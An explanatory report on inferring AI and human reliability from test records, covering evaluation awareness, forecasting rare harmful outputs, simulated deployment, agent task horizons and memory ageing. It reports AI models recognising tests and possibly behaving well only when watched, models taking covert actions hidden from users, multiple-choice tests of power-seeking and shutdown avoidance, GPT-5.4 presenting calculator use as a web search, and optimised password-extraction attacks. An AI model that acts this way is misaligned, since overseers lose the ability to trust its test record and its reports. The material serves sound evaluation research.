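Foster and Young tested several proposals for driving out mimics, the unskilled managers who pass as skilled. Paying the bonus only after ten years still leaves the mimic an expected bonus of $43.3 million, because the fund will be so large if it survives. Making him invest his own money in the fund does not deter him either, since on average his strategy loses no money. Fines for poor results could deter him, but a skilled manager would have to set aside money for a possible fine instead of investing it at her own high returns. Foster and Young show that any fine large enough to keep out the unskilled would keep out the skilled too.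 *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the published version of their work, concludes that no pay scheme can separate the two groups using their past returns alone. Investors also need to know what the manager holds and how he trades.

A mimic may sincerely believe that he can outsmart the market, and Foster and Young note that his sincerity makes no difference to his investors. His record can therefore hide a large risk even if an assessor has ruled out dishonesty.

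### AI systems that recognise tests

AI developers rely heavily on tests, so it matters whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well two successive models from the AI company Anthropic recognised evaluations. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Looking only at spontaneous remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests.

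Neither figure measures awareness exactly. The question may make a model suspect a test it had not noticed, so 45.5% could be too high. A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a model that labelled half of all conversations as tests at random would identify about half of the real tests.

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of awareness that they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six publicly downloadable models from four families. In every one, some layers (the successive stages of a model's calculations) distinguished evaluations from real use. This shows that the information is present in these models, but it may not affect how they behave.

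Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who edited models' written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being in a test. The edits changed how often the models took covert actions, which they hid from the people they worked for. The paper also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that models that mention a test often behave more safely. But Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of several downloadable models and found at most small effects on their answers.

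Aranguri and Bloom's correlation is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment by Schoen and colleagues, because a risky-looking request could both prompt a remark about testing and make a model more careful. If awareness of being tested does make some models behave better, their good record in tests may overstate how well they behave when they see no sign of a test. None of these results measures by how much, because they come from experiments and not from ordinary use.

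A model could also come to behave well only in tests without any plan to deceive, just as an unskilled manager may sincerely believe in his own record. If its training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests, it may learn to behave well when a situation looks like one. Deckenbach and colleagues, also cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that knowledge about evaluations that models pick up in training may make them safer even when they never mention a test.

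A cautious assessor could count only the tests that a model did not recognise as tests. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests and recognises 45.5% of them. The remaining 545 give a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of about 0.55%, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000. That is a modest loss, provided that the unrecognised tests resemble real use. But if the model mentioned an evaluation in 2.3% of the tests and she discarded only those, she would remove just 23 and still count hundreds that it recognised. The tests that are easiest to recognise may also be the ones with the most serious temptations, in which case discarding them would leave her with a record of easy cases.

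### Evidence that can tell them apart

Observing a system helps only in situations where a reliable system would probably act differently from one that behaves well only during tests. Ordinary use is the most direct source of such observations. Researchers measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars on real roads and found higher emissions than in the official laboratory tests. Repeating those tests would have given the same reassuring result each time.

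Ordinary use provides evidence only if failures would be discovered. A shop that never counts its stock will have no record of theft, whether or not its staff steal. If the owner counts the stock and would discover about half of all thefts, 1,000 clean shifts give her about as much evidence as 500 clean shifts would if she could discover every theft.

Unannounced checks provide the same kind of evidence, as long as the system doesn't recognise them. The table starts with the company's system after 500 clean trials, when it had a 5.9% probability of being test-only, and adds unannounced checks, all of them clean.

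| Share of checks that a test-only system would recognise | Probability that it is test-only after 20 clean checks | After 100 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 0.0002% |
| Half | 2.2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| All | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Twenty checks that the system cannot recognise are more informative than any number of announced trials. So few are enough because the example assumes that a system that behaves well only when tested fails on one ordinary trial in ten. If it failed on only one in 1,000, it would have a 98% chance of passing all 20. By the rule of three, the company would then need about 3,000 unrecognised checks to exclude that failure rate.

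Unannounced checks can also change behaviour. If a cashier knows that her manager secretly watches one shift in 20, but not which one, she may decide never to steal. The manager can then expect her to stay honest as long as the checks continue, but her clean record doesn't show whether she would steal if he stopped them.

The hardest evidence to collect is how someone behaves under real temptation. The treasurer's employer would learn most by leaving her alone with a sum large enough to be worth stealing, but that is the risk it wants to avoid. A staged temptation avoids the loss but works only if she believes it is real. It may be easier to limit what she can take. If nobody can move more than £100,000 without a second signature, and she would still certainly lose her job for stealing, even a dishonest treasurer has no reason to steal until two and a half years before she retires. Until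 then, the employer doesn't need to know whether she is honest, though the limit won't help it find out.

### How likely is sustained pretence?

The 5% prior in the company's example was invented, and it almost entirely determines the final 5.9%. In many settings the prior should be far smaller. A kettle, for example, cannot detect an inspector. If the prior probability that it works only when tested is one in a billion, the probability after 500 clean trials will still be about one in a billion, which is too small to worry about. Most people also behave decently when nobody is watching, but an employer who assumes that everyone does will sometimes be wrong.

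Pretending also requires sacrifices, which can make a record more informative. Kreps and Wilson found that an ordinary chain of shops in the model gives in at the first challenge if it is impatient enough. With the payoffs used earlier, this happens if it values profit from the next town at less than a third of the same profit now. A single price war would then prove that the chain is tough. Similarly, someone who needs money this week is unlikely to spend ten years earning an employer's trust.

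*Le Bureau des Légendes* models a double agent whom two rival intelligence agencies force to serve them both. The arrangement can last for a time but must collapse, because both agencies keep updating their beliefs, the risk of exposure accumulates, and cooperation unravels as the end approaches. This supports the view that long deceptions are hard to sustain. But a system that behaves well only when tested has to satisfy just its testers, not two suspicious agencies at once.

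A system that behaves well only when tested can also make mistakes. Suppose a test-only system fails to recognise one test in 100 and always misbehaves when it does. Its chance of passing 500 tests is the same as the careless system's, 0.7%, and the probability that the company's system is test-only falls from 5% to 0.04%. A long record under observation is therefore good evidence against pretence that is prone to such mistakes. A person can avoid them by behaving well whenever they are unsure whether they are being observed, but they then have to give up most opportunities to misbehave and wait for one when they are sure nobody is watching.

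The same calculation applies to AI models. Suppose a model recognises 45.5% of tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when asked, and misbehaves on one in ten of the tests it mistakes for real use. Its chance of passing 500 tests would be less than one in a billion, so a clean record would practically rule out that rate of misbehaviour. If it misbehaved on only one in 1,000 of the tests it mistook for real use, it would have a 76% chance of passing all 500.

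## From a small set of AI tests to use at large scale

Suppose a company tests a language model on 10,000 queries and gets no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, that bound still allows 300,000 harmful answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

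Counting clean answers cannot close this gap, because bounding the failure rate at one in a billion would take three billion clean tests. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead tried to learn more from each query.

### Measuring a probability instead of counting failures

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query, sent 1,000 times, can therefore produce 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a query produces the unwanted answer.

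Suppose two models each give harmless answers to the same 1,000 queries. The first had a one in a billion chance of giving a harmful answer to each query. The second had no chance of giving one to 999 of the queries and a 5% chance on the last, so it had a 95% chance of producing a clean record. Over a million uses with the same mix of queries, the first model will probably give no harmful answers and the second will give about 50. A count of failures leaves out near misses, such as this 5% chance or the damaged seals on Space Shuttle flights that returned safely. Measuring the probability of a harmful answer to each query reveals the difference between the models.

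Testers can calculate the probability that a model will produce one exact sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so they can measure a one in a billion chance without a billion attempts. But a model can word the same instructions in many ways, and this calculation covers only one of them. Testers can instead ask the same query many times and count the harmful answers. This is closer to what they want to know but takes much more computation, and 100 attempts will usually miss harmful answers that have a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing.

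### How the forecast works

The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw test queries at random from the kind expected in use, and measure each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, from about −2.6 for one in a million to 0.4 for one half.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and 1 in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
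4. Plot the logarithm of these shares against the scores, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is:

ln S = aψ + b

To forecast the score of the riskiest of n queries, the testers set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. They then convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose the test shows that 1 query in 100 has at least a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

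| Riskiest query in | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the line continues indefinitely, the average chance of a harmful answer across all queries is about 1.3 in a million, so a billion queries would produce about 1,300 harmful answers. The rule of three, applied to 1,000 clean answers, gives an upper bound of three million harmful answers for the same billion queries.

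The testers cannot get this figure by averaging their 1,000 measured probabilities. About 92% of the risk in this example comes from queries above the 1 in 1,000 level, and the test will contain only one or two of those, if any.

### Why the line might be straight

Engineers face a similar problem when they have 100 years of river levels and want to build for a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. They can learn little about such a flood from ordinary water levels, but the pattern among the highest levels may continue. Extreme value theory gives some support for this, because in many kinds of data the highest values come to follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which, at high enough scores, the share of queries above a given score falls by about the same factor with each equal increase in score.

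The theory doesn't guarantee that a test of 1,000 queries reaches the part of the curve where this holds. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the danger of extrapolating, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops.

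### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether models would explain how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used another model to generate 100,000 queries for each substance, used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the results on much larger sets, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that developers give a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own data elsewhere.

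The table shows the average error as a ratio between the forecast and the true value. The last column gives the error for a simpler method that assumes all the scores follow a bell curve.

| Forecast | Error of the straight-line method | Error of the bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
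| Chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole period of use | 20-fold | 320-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

For the riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the average error to be 50-fold, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The absolute errors were still small, averaging less than 0.02, because many of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

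The direction of an error matters as well as its size, because a forecast that is too low may lead a company to release a dangerous model. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve method's were too low 72% of the time.

Most of the chemical and biological forecasts concerned one exact sentence or keyword. As a more realistic check, Jones and colleagues put 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sampled at least 100 answers to each, and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. For the riskiest query, the forecasts were off by only about 1.5-fold on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether its chance of a harmful answer would exceed 50%.

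The multiple-choice results were weaker in the case that matters most, when no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In that case, estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve method. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

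These forecasts reached at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line a million-fold. Jones and colleagues argue that this is only a little further on a logarithmic plot, but they could not check this without generating the billion queries.

Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast while the model is in use, which would suit staged deployment. If each stage were 100 times as large as the set of measured queries, the company would never need to extend the line further than they have tested it.

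### Queries that the test leaves out

The calculation assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one set of generated queries. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new tasks for a more capable model, so a company's test queries may be easier than the ones it later receives.

Even a random sample can miss a small group of unusual queries. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 contains a trick that always produces a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, while a billion uses will include about 10,000. The probabilities measured on ordinary queries don't reflect the trick, so the line fitted to them can give a wrong forecast even if the fit is perfect.

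By the rule of three, 1,000 random queries cannot rule out a group of queries that makes up as much as 3 in 1,000 of the total. Any forecast below that level depends on assuming that no such group exists. Measuring probabilities gives testers far more information about the queries in their sample and others like them, but it doesn't remove this limit.

### Which way the forecasts err

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (ICML, 2026), Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where errors in the straight-line method come from. Even if the true line is straight, the method tends to overestimate risk. One reason is that the highest score in a sample usually lies further above the others than its rank implies, which tilts the fitted line.

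They calculated the size of this bias for a line fitted to ten scores. For a period of use 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast would be correct for a period about 460 times as large as the test. For a period 1,000 times as large, it would be correct for one nearly 10,000 times as large. This bias gives a useful safety margin and is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that most of their forecasts were too high.

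The true line may also curve. The forecast is too high if very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, and too low if they are more common. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several measures, including the length and toxicity of text, in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Both the size and the direction of the average error differed between measures, so no single correction would work for all of them.

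A forecast dangerously underestimates risk when a rare group of high-risk prompts is absent from the test but present in use. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. Nearly all the prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, but a few were attacks that a computer search had optimised against the model. In one illustrative case, the forecast gave the worst prompt a 35% chance of revealing the password, but the actual chance was 93%.

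### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum then asked whether developers could train a model so that its failures become easier to forecast. Their method repeatedly splits a collection of tasks into a small set that represents the test and a larger one that represents real use. It makes a forecast from the small set, compares it with the results on the larger one, and adjusts the model to reduce the error, which they call the forecastability loss.

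A model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In the illustrative case, after a simple version of the training, the forecast chance of the worst prompt revealing the password was 97.8% and the actual chance was 98.3%. The forecast was accurate, but the model was less safe than before. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that would reduce the forecast error by making a task riskier.

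In the main password experiment, each test had 44 prompts and each simulated period of use had 891. About 1 prompt in 300 was an optimised attack, so a test usually contained none and a period of use contained about three. The training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold for passwords the model had not seen in training, while ordinary training to keep passwords secret cut it less than 20-fold. Both kinds of training reduced the worst prompt's chance of success to practically zero, but ordinary training changed the model's responses to everyday prompts more than 100 times as much.

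The other experiment used a program that had to cross an 8 × 8 grid without stepping on traps. Most grids had no traps, but about 1.5 in 1,000 were full of them. With 96 grids in each test and 1,920 in use, trap-filled grids had about an 82% chance of being absent from the test but appearing in use. The new training cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary performance training did. After a further statistical correction, the reductions were 52-fold for the new training and 26-fold for ordinary training. The program's worst result also improved more under the new training.

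These experiments are small, and a larger language model benefited much less from the training. Its forecasts were already more accurate, and the training cut its squared error by a factor of only about 1.4 over three runs. A more basic limitation is that the training tasks in both experiments included examples of the rare group. A developer who already has such examples could test the model on them directly, and one who doesn't know the group exists can't include it in the training.

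### Searching for failures and looking inside the model

Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, had already studied a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how often a small language model would produce a particular token when given random inputs of a specified kind.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for oversampling them. If testers make a risky phrase 1,000 times as common as it is in real use, for example, they count each resulting failure as a thousandth of a failure. If the search misses a whole group of risky inputs, the estimate will be too low, just as it is when a random test misses them.

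The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the failure. It records the numbers the model calculates internally for ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and works out how often that distribution would produce the rare output. One version splits each set of numbers into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations.

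Recombining the parts assumes that they vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that the mathematical step that separates them makes them uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. If both parts tend to be extreme on the same inputs, recombining them at random will make joint extremes look rarer than they are.

In the original comparison, Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and that both were better than running the model on random inputs and counting how often the output appeared. They tested only single tokens from small models, so their results do not show how well either approach would predict a harmful answer from a large model.

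### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with what the models did after release. To make the forecasts, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. Another model then counted how many of the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Using real conversations addresses the mismatch between test queries and real ones, and makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested.

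OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use conversations that have caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13.

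The forecasts for GPT-5.4, one of the four models, are the strongest check because Williams and colleagues fixed them before looking at the results, although they had revised their method after the model's release. Overall, these forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They were closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and did best where the rate had changed substantially.

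The largest error was an underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as the way its tools worked. They estimate that their largest error would have been only about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the product perfectly. Forecasts can therefore be far off even with realistic queries if the rest of the test differs from real use.

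Outsiders cannot normally see a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 public WildChat conversations. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is still low enough for rough forecasts of common failures.

One weakness of the comparison with real use is that the same model judged the replies before and after release. Any misbehaviour it couldn't detect would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate.

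The simulation also counts failures instead of extrapolating from measured probabilities, so it cannot measure very rare ones. OpenAI does not expect it to measure failures that happen in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, though these could still happen up to 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that happens once in ten million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The straight-line method is meant to forecast failures this rare, but Jones and colleagues tested it only on generated queries, not against failures in real use.

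## From short AI tasks to long runs and long deployments

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs and editing files, until it has finished a task. A company that has tested one on ten-minute jobs may want to give it a job that lasts all day, or keep it in service for a year. These need separate forecasts, because a good record on long tasks is weak evidence about long service, and vice versa. An agent that files one invoice a minute for a year never does a long task, but its memory and surroundings have a year to change. An agent installed this morning may have to spend the day rewriting a program, which involves hundreds of steps that depend on each other.

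### The task horizon

The task horizon, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the usual measure of how long a task an agent can manage. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled professionals on most of them. It runs each agent on every task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

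Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. For Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

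A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, not to how long an agent can work unaided. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because 1,000 people could share them out. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

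Even at the 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success on most individual tasks is far from 50%. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third. After it has completed one of these tasks, it has an 83% chance of completing the same task again, but still only a 50% chance of completing a new one of the same length.

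### Ord's constant-rate hypothesis

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. Perhaps a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and the agent fails the whole task if it fails at any link. If its chance of failing is the same in every minute of human time, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is:

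0.5^(t/T)

T is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A higher success rate requires much shorter tasks. Under this formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. This is a weak test because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve and warns that they are not fully independent.

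The formula fit people less well. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be far below 20%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the figures may combine people of different abilities.

### A failure rate that falls

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton found the curve's shape parameter, k, to be significantly below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6, which means that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord abandoned his hypothesis of a constant failure rate because the result was the same for every model. A closer fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra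 adjustable number always fits better.

Newer models had lower failure rates at every length but about the same k. For people, k was about 0.37. So if an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the agent would succeed on 84% of tasks a tenth as long as that horizon, and the person on 74%. On tasks ten times as long as the horizon, the agent would succeed 6% of the time and the person 20%.

Ord describes the failure rate as declining while a task goes on, but METR's data compare success on tasks of different lengths and do not follow single runs minute by minute. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern by selection. Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks are easy ones on which an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, half are hard ones with a 50% horizon of half an hour, and the failure rate is constant within each kind. The agent then completes 59% of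 one-hour tasks. A single constant rate matching that result would predict 7% for five-hour tasks, but the agent completes 35%, nearly all of them easy.

Ord raised this possibility in 2025. METR observed that the same agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others of similar length, which supports the idea. If mixing is the whole explanation, an agent three hours into a task of known difficulty is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first.

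### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

METR fits a log-logistic curve, which puts the chance of success at 1/(1 + (t/T)^b), where b sets the steepness. According to Ord, Hamilton found that this curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The table compares both curves with a constant failure rate for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours. It uses a b of 0.83, which makes the log-logistic curve as steep as the Weibull curve at five hours.

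| Time a person needs | Success with a constant rate | Weibull curve (k = 0.6) | Log-logistic curve (b = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 77% | 79% |
| 5 minutes | 98.9% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 16 seconds | 71 seconds |

Between one hour and 20 hours, the last two columns differ by less than four percentage points, which is too little to detect with so few tasks. The curves diverge for short tasks, where each tenfold reduction in length cuts the chance of failure about fourfold on the Weibull curve and nearly sevenfold on the log-logistic one. The 99% horizons differ by a factor of 4.6 in this example, and Ord gives a factor of 20 for the curves fitted to the real data. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he regards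 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

More data would help only slowly. In 300 one-minute tasks, the Weibull curve in the table implies about seven failures and the log-logistic curve about three, but either count could easily occur by chance under either curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, in line with the rule of three. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% of them were impossible due to a design mistake, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

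A published 50% horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. A company that needs 99% reliability cannot work out from this figure which tasks the AI can do that reliably. It has to test the AI on the tasks it plans to assign.

### A study that seems to disagree

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) concluded that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate would imply. They gave ten openly available models 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task under each of two set-ups, and collected 23,392 attempts. In the simpler set-up, average success was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on those of five to 30 minutes, 50.5% on those of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

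Khanal and colleagues base their claim on two worked examples. In one, the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They assumed that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours have about four times as many steps, so a constant failure rate per step would give a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%. The model completed only 22% of these longer tasks.

But those tasks take a person at least six times as long as the shortest ones, and perhaps 30 times as long on average. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, the model would succeed on 19% of tasks six times as long and less than 0.1% of tasks 30 times as long. Its success rate fell more slowly than that with human time, which is METR's measure of task length, and this agrees with Hamilton's result. The two findings conflict only if we treat steps and human minutes as the same measure of length.

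For some purposes, the number of steps an agent takes may be a better measure of task length than the time a person would need. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while coding tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished work, the models averaged 0.90 on the shortest coding tasks and 0.44 on the longest. On document tasks, the score barely fell, from 0.74 to 0.71. A record on long document tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on long coding tasks, even if both take a person two hours.

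Many long attempts also went wrong early. GLM-4.5 Air, another of the models, failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% of attempts at the longest. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as agents persisting in early mistakes instead of correcting them. It could also mean that long tasks start with harder steps. The researchers cut off every attempt after a fixed number of steps, which may also have made long tasks more likely to fail.

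### Repeating the same task

Average success does not tell a user whether an agent that did a job today will do it again tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each task several times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, they score the task's consistency as:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest gets a consistency score of 1, while one that succeeds half the time on every task gets 0. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but only the first agent's user can learn which tasks to give it.

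Rabanser and colleagues also test whether an agent copes with faults in its tools and with small changes in wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". They combine these results with measures of consistency and of how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success to get an overall measure of reliability. Across 15 models released over two years, reliability on this measure improved much less than accuracy.

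Khanal and colleagues cite an older result from a test of customer-service tasks for a shop, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but had only a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task. If every attempt had been an independent 61% chance, the chance of eight successes would have been 2%. The agent was therefore more consistent than independent attempts would have been, but a user who needed the same job done correctly eight times in a row would still have had a 75% chance of at least one failure.

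### Unwanted actions in long runs

An agent can complete a task and still do something unwanted along the way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access. It built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

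OpenAI says that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss such actions, because a model that works for longer has more opportunities to take them. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unwanted action, a ten-step test has a 1% chance of revealing one, while a 1,000-step run has a 63% chance. Running more short tests would reveal this kind of failure, but not one that occurs only after an agent has met several obstacles in a row, because each test ends too soon. OpenAI's experience is good evidence that its earlier tests were incomplete, but not that length alone was the reason.

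### Agents that age without changing

An agent in service for a year may start each session with notes from earlier ones. This memory can grow and change while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a test of how these changes affect reliability. The researchers did 400 runs, each simulating 50 to 200 sessions with a user, using combinations of six models and ten memory systems. In the main experiments, the simulated user spent the first eight sessions mentioning facts that the agent would be tested on. The researchers asked about these facts after session 8 and then at intervals up to session 50.

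The table gives examples of the four kinds of ageing they distinguish, measured at session 50 with an older and a newer OpenAI model.

| Kind of ageing | What goes wrong | Type of memory in this example | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Rewriting the memory drops a fact | Running summary | 88% of facts missing | 56% of facts missing |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out a stored fact | Search of the full history | Accuracy down 37 points | Accuracy down 37 points |
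| Revision | The agent gives an out-of-date value | MemoryOS, which keeps old values | 87% of changed values | 85% of changed values |
| Maintenance | A different model takes over the memory at session 30 | Notes the model manages itself | 21 points fewer facts lost after a switch to GPT-6 Luna | 18 points more facts lost after a switch to GPT-4o mini |

An early test would have missed most of the interference. With GPT-4o mini searching the full history, accuracy on facts fell from about 95% at session 8 to 58% at session 50. The history still contained every fact, but searches increasingly returned similar entries, such as an uncle's library membership number instead of the user's own. The agent rarely said it did not know, so its wrong answers were hard to distinguish from correct ones.

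Using a stronger model did not change the interference loss in the table, because the search system chose which entries the model saw. But when the model wrote and managed its own notes, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna throughout cut the share of missing facts from 76% to 9%.

Replacing the model partway through could do harm even if the new one was better overall. Zhu and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the newer Haiku 5.5 at session 30 in a system that repeatedly consolidates its notes. By session 50, the agent had lost a share of its stored facts that was 64 percentage points higher than in runs without the switch. Systems that only search stored records lost almost nothing in such a switch.

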